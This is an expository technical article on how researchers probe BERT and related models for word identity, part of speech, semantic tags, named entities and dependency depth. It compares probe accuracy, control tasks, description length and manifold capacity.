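# Word identity, part of speech, semantic tags, entity types and dependency depth as tests of what contextual word representations encode

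## Contextual representations and the five kinds of labels

Language models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, turn each word of a sentence into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. This vector is called a *contextual representation* because it depends on the surrounding words as well as the word itself. For example, "face" has one vector in "a familiar face" and another in "they face a fine". Earlier systems such as word2vec and GloVe used the same vector for a word in every sentence.

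The numbers in a contextual word vector are learned in training, and inspecting them one by one reveals very little. Researchers therefore collect vectors for many words in many sentences, group them by a known linguistic label, and check whether the vectors that share a label are separate from the rest. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (Mamou et al., 2020) applies this check to the same models with five kinds of labels. The labels are the word itself, its part of speech (noun, verb and so on), its semantic tag (what it contributes to the meaning of the sentence, such as negation), its named-entity type (whether it belongs to the name of a person, a place or the like) and its dependency depth (how many grammatical links separate it from the main word of the sentence).

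### How BERT turns a sentence into vectors

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a model in two sizes. Most of the results on the five labels come from the smaller one, which has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

BERT first splits the text into tokens, using a vocabulary of 30,000 entries. Common words have their own entries, and BERT splits rarer words into pieces. For example, "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", where the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. Each token then gets an input vector, which is the sum of learned vectors for the token, its position in the sequence, and the text segment it belongs to (BERT can take two segments at once).

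That sum is layer 0, and it contains nothing about the neighbouring words. If "face" comes third in two sentences, its layer-0 vector is the same in both, even if it is a verb in one and a noun in the other. In Mamou and colleagues' part-of-speech data, 0.032% of the pairs of words had identical vectors at layer 0 despite having different tags, and none did in the higher layers.

Each of the 12 layers above layer 0 computes a new vector for every position from all the vectors of the layer below. Self-attention first brings in a weighted mixture of information from the other positions, and a small network then transforms each position's vector separately. In BERT the mixture draws on words to the left and right, while in left-to-right models such as OpenAI's GPT it draws only on earlier words. If each word in "London can face every storm" is a single token, BERT produces 13 vectors per word,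 counting layer 0, and 65 for the sentence. From layer 1 on, the vector for "face" can contain information about "can" and "storm".

The labels apply to words, but BERT produces a vector for each token. When a word is split into several tokens, Mamou and colleagues average the tokens' vectors. Devlin and colleagues used the first token in their test on named entities. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) used the last in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*. Li and Subramani (2025) also used the last in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, citing evidence that the meaning of the whole word gathers there. The choice makes no difference for single-token words such as "can" or "every", but it may for rare words and unusual names, which is a reason not to read much into small gaps between scores from different papers.

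### Training on hidden words, and the two kinds of vector it allows

BERT learned from about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, with no linguistic labels attached. Its main training task is to fill in missing words. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and BERT has to predict the original token at each of those positions from the top-layer vector there. (A second task, judging whether one passage follows another, matters little for single words.)

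In training, a special mask token replaces the picked token in 80% of cases, a random word replaces it in 10%, and it stays unchanged in the remaining 10%. Devlin and colleagues give the example "my dog is hairy", with "hairy" as the pick, which becomes "my dog is apple" when the replacement is random. They added the last two cases because the mask token never occurs in ordinary use, so a model trained only on masks would meet unfamiliar input when applied. Nothing in the input marks which visible words are genuine and which are random substitutes, so BERT has to maintain a context-based representation at every position, including those where the word is not masked.

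A researcher can therefore take two different vectors for the same word in the same sentence. The *unmasked* vector comes from running the model on the original sentence. The *masked* vector comes from replacing the word with the mask token and taking the vector at that position. Mamou and colleagues label the masked vector with the category of the word to be predicted. In "London can [blank] every storm", they label the vector at the blank as "face" and as a verb, although "face" was not in the input.

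At layer 0, an unmasked vector encodes the word but no context. A masked vector encodes neither at that layer. Apart from position, it is identical for every hidden word in the corpus, so anything it later encodes about the word must come from the surrounding words. Consistent with this difference, Mamou and colleagues found that different words become easier to separate from layer to layer when masked and harder when unmasked. A statement such as "BERT's upper layers contain more about part of speech" is therefore ambiguous until the reader knows which kind of vector it refers to. Masked vectors isolate what the context supplies, though applications use unmasked ones.

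In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) offer an explanation, based on the training task, for why information about a visible word fades. They trained networks of the same design on the same text with different objectives, then estimated how much each layer's vector still revealed about the input token. In the network trained to predict hidden words, this information declined through the lower layers and recovered in the top two. They call these phases context encoding and token reconstruction. At positions where a random word had replaced the original, information about the visible word fell in successive layers, while information about the true word rose. This fits the training task, since the top layer has to produce the original word whatever the input shows. In their left-to-right network, which is trained to predict the next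 word at each position, information about the current word declined without recovering.

Voita and colleagues used their own networks, not BERT, and they acknowledge that estimates of the information in vectors with hundreds of dimensions are rough. Still, their account gives a reason to expect that the layer at which a label stands out depends on the training task as well as on the label.

### What a probe is

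The most common tool for testing whether these vectors encode a label is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the vectors of a finished model. To build one for parts of speech, a researcher runs labelled sentences through BERT, stores the vectors from one layer, and trains the classifier to predict each word's tag from its vector alone. BERT's weights stay fixed during this training. The researcher then scores the probe on words left out of its training and repeats the process for the other layers.

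Most probes are linear. For a vector $h$, a linear probe gives each category $c$ a score

$$s_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$$

and predicts the category with the highest score. The weights $w_c$ and the constant $b_c$ are all it learns. Two categories $c$ and $d$ tie where $(w_c - w_d)\cdot h + (b_c - b_d) = 0$, which is the equation of a flat surface, so a linear probe can only divide the space with flat cuts. With 33 parts of speech and vectors of 768 numbers it has 25,377 adjustable numbers. BERT has 110 million.

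Liu and colleagues kept their probes linear to find out what can be extracted *easily*. A large classifier might compute the label from simpler information in the vectors, so its success would be weaker evidence of what BERT encodes. However, as they point out, a low score from a linear probe can mean either that the vector lacks the information or that the probe is too weak to extract it. Mamou and colleagues trained few classifiers of this sort and relied mainly on manifold capacity, which measures how many groups of same-label vectors hyperplanes can separate per dimension of the space.

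### One sentence labelled five ways

Here is the example sentence with all five labels.

| Label | London | can | face | every | storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | London | can | face | every | storm |
| Part of speech | NNP (proper noun) | MD (modal) | VB (verb, base form) | DT (determiner) | NN (singular noun) |
| Semantic tag | GPE (geo-political entity) | POS (possibility) | EXS (untensed simple event) | AND (universal quantification) | CON (concept) |
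| Named entity | B-GPE | O | O | O | O |
| Dependency depth | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The parts of speech follow the Penn Treebank, a corpus of English, much of it financial news, with hand-checked grammatical annotation.

*Towards Universal Semantic Tagging* (Abzianidze and Bos, 2017) lists "can" as an example of possibility and "every" as an example of AND. The AND tag fits "every" because the sentence means that London can face this storm, and that storm, and the next one. "Face" is untensed because the modal verb leaves it in its bare form, and "storm" is a concept, as "dog" is. All five tags also exist in the earlier tagset of *Semantic Tagging with Deep Residual Networks* (Bjerva, Plank and Bos, 2016). The abbreviation POS can confuse readers because it usually stands for "part of speech" but means possibility as a semantic tag and marks a possessive ending in the Penn Treebank's list,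 which *POS Tags* reproduces.

The BIO scheme for named entities labels every word, including the large majority that belong to no name. The prefix B marks the first word of a name, the prefix I marks each later word in it, and the label O marks a word outside any name. "New York" would be B-GPE followed by I-GPE.

A word's dependency depth is the number of links between it and the root of a tree in which every word except the root attaches to another word. Here the root is "face", at depth 0. Its subject, "London", and its object, "storm", are at depth 1, and "every", which attaches to "storm", is at depth 2. The depth of "can" depends on the annotation scheme. The *aux* guideline of Universal Dependencies, a project that annotates many languages under one scheme, treats modal verbs as function words attached to the main verb, which puts "can" at depth 1. A scheme that made the modal the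 root would put "can" at depth 0, "face" at 1, "storm" at 2 and "every" at 3.

### The five label sets

Mamou and colleagues took the labels from three bodies of annotated text.

| Label | Annotated text | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Word | Penn Treebank | The 80 most frequent words |
| Part of speech | Penn Treebank | The 33 most frequent tags |
| Semantic tag | Semantic tagging data credited to Abzianidze and Bos | The 61 most frequent tags |
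| Named entity | OntoNotes | 18 types, each with B and I forms, plus O |
| Dependency depth | Penn Treebank | 22 depths, from 0 to 21 |

They drew 50 random examples from each category and averaged their measurements over five such draws. Equal samples keep "the" from dominating the results, but they also mean that the tests weight categories equally rather than by how often they occur in running text. The deepest dependency levels, 18 to 21, have only 12, 12, 5 and 4 examples.

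The word set is the most selective of the five. Its 80 members are mostly function words, with some vocabulary from the business pages ("stock", "shares", "inc."). Only "can" from the example sentence would qualify. The part-of-speech set is nearly complete. *The Penn Treebank POS Tagset* has 36 tags for words, and the set lacks only those for list markers, symbols and interjections. The 18 entity types cover 11 kinds of name, such as persons and organisations, and 7 kinds of value, such as dates and sums of money. With the prefixes, they allow up to 37 labels. Several of the semantic tags, such as QUA and LOC, are puzzling because they appear in the 2016 tagset of Bjerva and colleagues but not in the 2017 version that Mamou and colleagues cite.

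Mamou and colleagues explain their choice of these five only by saying that they wanted word-level categories from common tasks that target different phenomena. The requirement that every word have a label rules out many alternatives. Part of speech, semantic tags and named entities were all in the suite of seventeen probing tasks that Liu and colleagues had assembled a year earlier (with a different corpus for the entities). Many of the other tasks in that suite don't meet the requirement, because they concern pairs of words, such as whether two expressions refer to the same thing, or apply only to prepositions or to words for events. Mamou and colleagues added word identity and dependency depth, which widen the range from information given by a word's spelling to information that depends on the structure of the whole sentence. Depth is also the only one of the five that is a number on a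 scale rather than a category.

### "Lower-level" and "higher-level"

Many researchers order the five kinds of labels from the surface of language up to structure and meaning. They call part of speech "lower-level" and semantic or entity information "higher-level". They often add that a network's layers follow the same order, with word forms and simple grammar near the bottom and meaning near the top. This is a separate claim, about networks rather than language, and it is a hypothesis that the five label sets can test. If it holds, parts of speech should stand out at an earlier layer than entity types do.

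The first claim is less secure than it looks. Mamou and colleagues introduce part of speech as a label for lower-level syntax, but later cite it as an example of "higher level linguistic categories" because by then they are comparing it with the word itself. A deeper problem is that a single label set mixes words whose label follows from their form with words whose label depends on context. In the example sentence, "every" would be a determiner anywhere, but "face" is a verb only because of the words around it, and "London" is a city here but a novelist in another sentence. A result averaged over the set may therefore depend mostly on the proportion of each kind of word. Dependency depth is the only one of the five labels that a word's form never determines.

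The second claim is also in doubt. Liu and colleagues suggest that some high-level semantic information appears in upper layers because it is "incidentally useful" for the training task, not because those layers specialise in meaning. Li and Subramani object that the layered picture is based on first-generation models such as BERT and GPT-2. They tested 25 models, up to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but only for word identity and inflection (such as plural and past tense), not for semantic tags, entity types or dependency depth.

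## How the presence of a category is measured

To compare layers or labels, researchers need a measure of how clearly the vectors separate one category from the others. Most use the accuracy of a probe, which is easy to obtain. But accuracy depends heavily on how well the word form alone predicts the category, and a large enough probe can raise it by memorising words. Description length and manifold capacity avoid some of these problems but have others.

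### Probe accuracy and its baselines

Liu and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every task and every layer of BERT. They also trained linear probes on GloVe vectors, which, like layer 0, contain no information about context. The GloVe and layer 0 baselines indicate how well a linear probe can perform each task from the word form alone.

| Label | GloVe | Layer 0 | Best layer | Layer 12 | Best earlier system |
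|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.49 | 89.99 | 96.95 (layer 6) | 96.09 | 97.96 |
| Semantic tag | 80.92 | 82.25 | 93.72 (layer 6) | 92.34 | 95.15 |
| Named entity | 53.22 | 53.50 | 82.71 (layer 9) | 80.64 | 91.38 |

The last column gives the score of the best published system that did not use pretrained contextual vectors. These systems were built specifically for their tasks, and a linear probe on BERT scores within about a point of the best part-of-speech tagger.

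The first two rows show the percentage of words labelled correctly. The entity row can't show this percentage, because a probe that labelled every word O (not part of a name) would get most words right and score above 53.5 without finding any names. Entity recognition tests normally report F1, the harmonic mean of the share of predicted names that are correct and the share of true names that the system finds.

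GloVe and layer 0 differ by less than 1.4 points in every row, even though they were trained with different methods on different text, so both scores plausibly reflect mostly the word form. A probe with no context already reaches 90 on parts of speech but only 53 on entities, so a score of 96.95 on parts of speech is a smaller improvement than 82.71 on entities.

One remedy is to compare the three labels by their gain over the layer-0 score, but their ranking then depends on how one expresses the gain.

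| Label | Gain over layer 0, in points | Share of the shortfall from 100 removed | Share of the gap to the best earlier system closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 7.0 | 70% | 87% |
| Semantic tag | 11.5 | 65% | 89% |
| Named entity | 29.2 | 63% | 77% |

Entities gain the most points by a wide margin, but they also had the most room to improve. Layer 0 falls 10 points short of 100 for parts of speech and 46.5 points short for entities. The best layer removes between 63% and 70% of the shortfall for all three labels, with parts of speech slightly ahead. Semantic tags come first when the comparison is with the best earlier system. None of these three measures is clearly the right one. Gains in points don't account for the room for improvement, the shortfall is measured from 100, which may be out of reach where the annotation contains errors, and the earlier systems may have been better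 on some tasks than on others. The entity score is also in a different unit from the other two. Anyone who claims that "context matters more for entities than for parts of speech" therefore needs to say which measure they are using.

Comparisons between layers for a single label are safer, since the data and the unit stay the same, but the differences can be tiny. For parts of speech, all the scores from layer 4 to layer 10 lie within 0.41 points of each other. Layer 6 scores highest, but only 0.03 points above layer 7, which would be 15 words in a test set of 50,000. The scores are better described as a broad plateau in the middle of the network than as a peak at layer 6.

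Liu and colleagues also used ELMo to test whether their low scores came from missing information or from a weak probe. ELMo is a contextual model from 2018 that processes a sentence word by word with recurrent networks instead of using self-attention. The researchers strengthened the probe in two ways that added nearly the same number of parameters. One version had a hidden layer, so it could learn curved boundaries, but its input was still a single word's vector. The other put a small recurrent network before the linear probe, so it could combine the vectors of several words.

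On entities, adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raised the score from 82.85 to 87.19, and the recurrent probe did about equally well. Liu and colleagues conclude that the single vector already contained the information, but the linear probe lacked the capacity to extract it. The recurrent probe did clearly better on a sentence-structure task, which is to label the phrase three levels above a word in the parse tree. The linear probe scored 67.50, the probe with a hidden layer 78.80 and the recurrent probe 84.96, so the vectors of other words contained information that the word's own vector lacked. If BERT resembles ELMo here, the entity row in the first table understates how much entity information BERT's vectors contain.

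### Control tasks

A stronger probe makes correct labels harder to interpret. If it labels "storm" as a noun, it may be relying on something that the vectors of nouns have in common. Or it may be identifying the word as "storm" and reproducing the tag that "storm" had in the training data, which only requires the vector to encode which word it is.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) built a test for this kind of memorisation. For each word form in the corpus, they drew a part-of-speech tag at random, with the same tag frequencies as in the real data. They gave every occurrence of the word that tag, so "storm" might be a modal in every sentence, and trained the same probe on the new labels. Because the tags in this *control task* are random, the probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag, and it has no basis for predicting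 the tag of a word that never occurs in the training data. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, using the Penn Treebank and 45 tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
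| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes score almost the same on the real tags but differ by up to almost 29 points on the control task. A probe with 1,000 hidden units can learn an arbitrary tag for nearly every word, so its 97.3 is weak evidence that ELMo's vectors group words by part of speech. The linear probe's 97.2 is better evidence, though its control score of 71.2 means it can also memorise a good deal. Smaller probes lost almost no accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, a common way to restrain a classifier by switching off random inputs during training, slightly reduced the selectivity of the large hidden-layer probe, to 4.1.

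The probes also made different mistakes. The hidden-layer probe was better at telling nouns from adjectives, but it often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined two separate cues, that the word looks plural and that it is part of a name. If so, the probe constructed the category itself, and its output is a poor guide to how ELMo organises proper nouns.

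Selectivity can also change which layer seems to encode parts of speech better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2) than on its second (96.6), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang attribute this to words being easier to identify from the first layer, which lets the probe rely more on word identity. They also tested a linear probe on the output of an untrained recurrent network that mixed ELMo's input word vectors at random. Its accuracy was still 96.3, with a selectivity of 20.6. ELMo's second layer is therefore barely better than random mixing by accuracy, but well ahead by selectivity. The same concern applies to BERT, where information about a visible word fades between the lower and the upper layers.

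It is less clear how to use control tasks for the other labels. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo for the word that each word attaches to in the dependency tree. Their control task gave every word form a fixed rule, such as "attach to the first word". A hidden-layer probe scored 92.3 on the real task and 93.0 on the control task, a selectivity of −0.7. This means the control task was slightly easier for the probe than the real one, not that ELMo lacks information about the tree. Selectivity is therefore hard to compare between tasks of different difficulty.

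Control tasks are harder to design for named entities than for parts of speech. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) probed seven multilingual models in six languages and used a control task for parts of speech. Selectivity was positive in every language except Igbo. It rose through the middle layers, peaked in the deeper ones and dipped slightly at the end. For entities, they dropped the control task because there is no obvious way to assign random labels to multi-word names. Independent random labels for "New" and "York", for example, would seldom form a valid name. They instead subtracted the F1 score of a probe trained on the same network with random weights, so the paper's part-of-speech and entity results are on different scales.

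### The case against penalising memory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to control tasks on two grounds. The simpler objection is that a lookup table solves them. The table stores the tag of every word in the training data, returns it whenever the word comes up again, and answers with the most frequent tag otherwise. If $u$ is the share of test words that are new and $m$ is the share of tags that equal the most frequent one, its accuracy is

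$$1 - u(1 - m)$$

If 3% of the words are new and the most frequent tag covers 13%, for instance, the table scores 97.4% without any model of language. A control task also removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting, because it gives a word like "love" one fixed tag when in English it can be a noun or a verb. Knowing a language includes memorising which words are nouns, so Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to prefer probes that memorise poorly.

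Their deeper objection concerns what a probe should measure. They propose mutual information, the amount by which the vector $R$ reduces uncertainty about the tag $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before seeing the vector, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains after. Nobody can compute the second term exactly, but a probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, is never lower than it, so a better probe gives a closer estimate. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex, and it makes no sense to ask whether the vectors encode the tags or the probe has learned the task.

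Pimentel and colleagues conclude from the same framework that a perfect probe would yield facts about English and none about BERT. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about the tags than the sentence does. They also can't contain less, under the mild assumption that different sentences never produce exactly the same vector. Sets of vectors could still differ in how easily a probe can extract the tags. Pimentel and colleagues call for a rigorous definition of ease but do not offer one.

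This consequence weakens their advice to use the largest probe. If every layer above layer 0 contains the same information in principle, those layers can differ only in how easily the information can be extracted. A probe with unlimited capacity and data would not detect that difference, so some limit on the probe is necessary.

Pimentel and colleagues compared the multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word form a fixed vector, in eleven languages. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. The fastText vectors reduced it to 0.39 bits and BERT's reduced it to 0.23. Pimentel and colleagues describe the difference of 0.16 as a small gain, 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. It is also 41% of the uncertainty that fastText left, so the choice of baseline matters as much here as it did with accuracy. In six of the eleven languages, BERT's estimated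 gain was zero or negative. In theory that can't happen, since BERT's vector identifies the word as well as the context. Pimentel and colleagues attribute it to probes that learned imperfectly from limited data.

### A conflict between two checks

Control tasks and random-weight networks are both used to separate what the probe learned from what the model encodes. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) found that they can give opposite results. The study used GPT-2, a left-to-right model that OpenAI released in 2019, and compared two ordinary probes with a method that has no separate classifier. GPT-2 received the sentence, a separator and the word in question, and its prediction of the next symbol was taken as the label. GPT-2's own weights stayed fixed, and the only trained part was a prefix of 200 artificial tokens at the start of the input, which steered the model towards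 the task.

| Method | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity | Real tags, random-weight GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 |

Prompting is the worst of the three methods by selectivity but the best by the random-weight check, because it learned almost nothing from a GPT-2 with random weights. It scored 13.14 on that network, close to the 12.58 obtained by always guessing the most frequent tag, while the hidden-layer probe scored 47.89.

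To explain the conflict, Li and colleagues ran the control task on the random-weight network as well. Prompting fell from 74.48 to 7.66, and the other two methods also dropped. This contradicts the premise that a control task can only be learned by the probe itself. The probe has to identify the word before it can recall the tag, and a trained GPT-2 makes words far easier to identify than a random one does. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers already pointed this way. Selectivity is a joint property of the probe and the vectors, so a low value may mean that the probe is too powerful, or simply that the vectors preserve word identity well. It remains useful for comparing probes on the same vectors. (The linear probe in the table used only GPT-2's last layer, while the hidden-layer probe used a mixture of layers, so the gap between those two rows has more than one cause.)

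### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily labels can be predicted from vectors. They imagine a sender who has the vectors and their labels, and a receiver who has only the vectors, and they count the bits the sender needs to transmit the labels.

Without any model, sending one of $K$ possible labels takes $\log_2 K$ bits, which is about 5.5 bits for 45 parts of speech. If the sender and receiver share a probe that assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, sending that label takes only $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.014 bits when $p = 0.99$. But the receiver doesn't have the probe at the start, so a fair count has to include the bits needed to convey it.

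In the *online code*, the two sides build the probe together. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a model. Both sides train the same probe on them, and the sender uses it to encode the next portion. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue, with the amount of data roughly doubling at each step, until all the labels are across. The total length is

$$L = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S} \sum_{j \in B_s} -\log_2 q_{s-1}(y_j \mid x_j)$$

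where $B_1$ to $B_S$ are the successive portions, $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first one, $x_j$ and $y_j$ are the vector and label of word $j$, and $q_{s-1}$ is the probe trained on all the portions before $B_s$. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the vectors, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the code is short. Arbitrary labels are expensive, because nothing predicts the tag of a new word until the sender has transmitted it at least once.

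Voita and Titov also tried a *variational code*, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and adds them to the bits needed for the labels. The two codes gave similar results. They applied both to Hewitt and Liang's task, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, the kind that memorises well. The lengths below are for the online code, in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control task | Length, real tags | Length, control task |
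|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 1, accuracy on the real tags and on the random control tags differs by less than 6 points, but the control tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. The training data has about 950,000 words, so the real tags take about 0.1 bits per word and the control tags about 0.55. At layer 0, accuracy is higher for the control tags than for the real ones, but the real tags still have the shorter description length. Voita and Titov also report that description length was stable across ten probe settings while accuracy was not, so researchers don't need to search for a suitably weak probe.

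This partly answers Pimentel and colleagues, because a probe may memorise freely but each memorised word adds to the description length. Word identity still influences the measure, though. In ELMo, both the real tags and the control labels take fewer bits to send at layer 1 than at layer 2. The result for the control labels shows that words are easier to identify at layer 1, which may account for part of the reduction for the real tags. The shorter description of the real tags may therefore not settle the dispute about ELMo's layers in favour of layer 1.

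### Manifold capacity

Mamou and colleagues used a measure from computational neuroscience that doesn't involve a trained tagger. They treated all the vectors that share a category as one cloud, called a *class manifold*, and measured how many of these clouds a space can hold before hyperplanes can no longer separate them. Stephenson, Feather and colleagues had already applied the method to speech-recognition networks in *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition* (2019), which defines the method's terms more fully.

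Take $P$ classes in a space of $N$ dimensions and toss a coin for each class. The classes that come up heads form one group and the rest form the other. Stephenson and colleagues call such a split a *random dichotomy*. It counts as separable if a single hyperplane has every vector of the heads classes on one side and every vector of the tails classes on the other. With many dimensions almost every dichotomy is separable, and with few dimensions almost none is. In between is a critical number of dimensions, $N_c$, at which half of them are. Manifold capacity is

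$$\alpha = \frac{P}{N_c}$$

A high capacity means that the classes need few dimensions each.

Mamou and colleagues found $N_c$ directly by trial. They chose a number of dimensions, drew 51 random dichotomies and counted how many were separable. If more than half were separable, they tried fewer dimensions; otherwise they tried more. They stopped when the fraction was within 0.05 of one half. For their main results, they instead used a formula from statistical physics that estimates capacity from the shape of the clouds. The two methods agreed closely on BERT.

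In one experiment, they fine-tuned BERT on part-of-speech tagging by training its weights further on labelled examples. The capacity of the 33 part-of-speech classes rose from 0.0903 after the first update to 0.2361 after the fiftieth. The critical number of dimensions, at which an arbitrary two-way grouping of the parts of speech has an even chance of being separable, therefore fell from 33/0.0903, or about 365, to 33/0.2361, or about 140. This was a drop from about half of BERT's 768 dimensions to less than a fifth.

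#### Radius, dimension and centre correlation

The formula links capacity to three properties of the clouds. Two of them depend on *anchor points*, the representative points of each cloud that determine where a separating hyperplane can go. Vectors deep inside a cloud have less effect on where it can go.

- *Manifold radius* is the average distance of the anchor points from the centre of the cloud, relative to the length of the centre's own vector. A cloud of a given size is easier to separate if its centre is far from the origin.
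- *Manifold dimension* is roughly the number of directions in which the anchor points spread out. A cloud that varies in few directions leaves a hyperplane more freedom.
- *Centre correlation* is the average absolute correlation between the centres of different clouds. It is high when the centres lie along similar directions.

Capacity tends to rise as the classes' radius, their dimension and the correlation between their centres fall. Measuring these three quantities therefore lets researchers describe how a network separates its classes, as well as how much. For example, in a speech network trained to recognise words, Stephenson and colleagues found that word classes became more separable in the later layers because their radius and dimension shrank. Before training, the centres grew more correlated from layer to layer, and training greatly reduced that correlation.

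The overall capacity is the harmonic mean of the classes' contributions, so the worst-separated classes have a large influence. If half the classes contributed 0.4 and the other half 0.05, the ordinary average would be 0.225, but the capacity would be 0.089. A change in capacity may therefore come from a few poorly separated classes.

#### The floor

Capacity never falls to zero, because hyperplanes can separate some groupings even of meaningless classes. For single points with random labels, a classical result puts the limit at two points per dimension. If a class of $M$ vectors has no structure, it is as hard to handle as $M$ unrelated points, so the lowest capacity to expect is

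$$\alpha_{\text{floor}} = \frac{2}{M}$$

With 50 vectors per class, the floor on capacity is 0.04. At that capacity, unstructured part-of-speech classes would need 33/0.04 = 825 dimensions, more than BERT has. A capacity of 0.0903 is a little over twice the floor, and 0.2361 is almost six times it. At the other extreme, if every class shrank to a single point, capacity would be 2.

The floor depends on the sample size, so raw capacities from different studies are not comparable. With 20 vectors per class, the floor is 0.1, so a capacity of 0.0903 would be impossible. When classes differ in size, $M$ is the average class size. The four deepest dependency levels have only 33 examples in total, which lowers the average for dependency depth to about 42 and raises its floor to 0.047. Stephenson and colleagues divide capacity by the floor to allow for differences in sample size. Mamou and colleagues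 usually divide by the value at the first layer instead, which makes trends easy to compare across labels but doesn't show which label is better separated at that layer.

Mamou and colleagues checked the method in two ways. They first shuffled the labels, so that each "class" became a random collection of vectors. Capacity then closely matched the floor for every label and layer, with both masked and unmasked vectors. A capacity clearly above the floor therefore reflects a real link between the vectors and the labels.

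With visible words, capacity above the floor need not reflect anything that BERT learned. The other check used a network with random weights. With visible words, its capacity at layer 0 was above the floor, though below that of trained BERT, and it stayed about the same in the higher layers. Even with random weights, a word has the same input vector each time it occurs, apart from its position. The vectors of "the" therefore form a tight cloud, and a category made up of few words is somewhat clustered too. The same effect inflates probe accuracy. Masked vectors avoid it because the hidden word is absent from the input. With masked vectors, the random network's capacity fell from layer to layer, so any rise in trained BERT must come from training.

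#### Capacity compared with accuracy

During the fine-tuning experiment, capacity and F1 on tagging rose together, with a correlation of 0.93. This is weak evidence that the two are interchangeable, because it comes from five checkpoints of a single training run, in which nearly any measure of progress would rise. At the first checkpoint, F1 was only 0.04 but capacity was already twice its floor, probably because the tagger's new output layer had barely been trained, while BERT's vectors already had considerable structure. The two measures can even move in opposite directions between layers, since the vectors of each single word may become better separated by part of speech while the clouds as a whole become more entangled.

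Capacity can still vary widely when probe accuracy is close to its ceiling, as it is across much of BERT, where linear probes for parts of speech all score between 96% and 97%. Measuring capacity also doesn't require choosing a probe size or an amount of training data, and each change in capacity can be traced to its three geometric components.

For many purposes, though, accuracy is the more informative measure. It is calculated on words that the probe did not train on, while capacity describes only how separable the sampled vectors are. Accuracy also reflects how often each tag occurs in running text, and researchers can list the errors behind it, as Hewitt and Liang did with "Systems". Capacity depends on whether hyperplanes can separate arbitrary groupings of tags, such as modals and plural nouns together from everything else, which no tagger needs to do. A linear probe can identify modals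 perfectly in a space where many of those groupings cannot be separated. Neither measure suits dependency depth very well, because both treat confusing depth 3 with depth 4 as no better than confusing it with depth 15.

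## Word identity

Word identity is the simplest of the five labels, and the only one for which researchers know in advance what layer 0 contains. At an unmasked position the word is the input, so if it is harder to recover from higher layers, the layers have overwritten it or changed how they encode it. At a masked position BERT has to predict the word, so recovering it there measures how much the context adds. Word identity also needs no human annotation, so there are no annotation errors to allow for.

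Researchers who probe a vector for any of the other four labels usually assume that it still represents its original word, for example that the vector at "storm" still represents "storm". *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) questions this assumption, because self-attention mixes in information from other positions at every layer. The paper calls a vector *identifiable* if a classifier can recover which token of the sentence it came from. It also criticises earlier probing studies for ignoring how much information about the original word remained in the vectors they tested.

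### Word clouds in BERT

For *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, Mamou and colleagues measured the manifold capacity of 80 frequent words at each layer of BERT. In masked vectors, the clouds of different words separated from layer to layer. Their radius and dimension shrank, and their centres became less correlated. In unmasked vectors, capacity was highest at layer 0 and then fell steeply, while the three geometric properties moved the other way. The researchers report similar trends for three variants of BERT (RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT) and for OpenAI's first GPT. (One sentence in the paper's supplement gives the two directions the wrong way round. The main text, the figures and the rest of that paragraph all agree with the description here.)

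In unmasked vectors, capacity fell by about 0.6 for words but only 0.06 for semantic tags. If these are raw capacities, as they appear to be, words must have started at 0.64 or higher, because capacity with 50 examples per class can't fall below about 0.04. At layer 0, the 80 words would then have needed at most 125 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Capacity for semantic tags started lower and had less room to fall, so the tenfold difference probably overstates how much better BERT preserved them.

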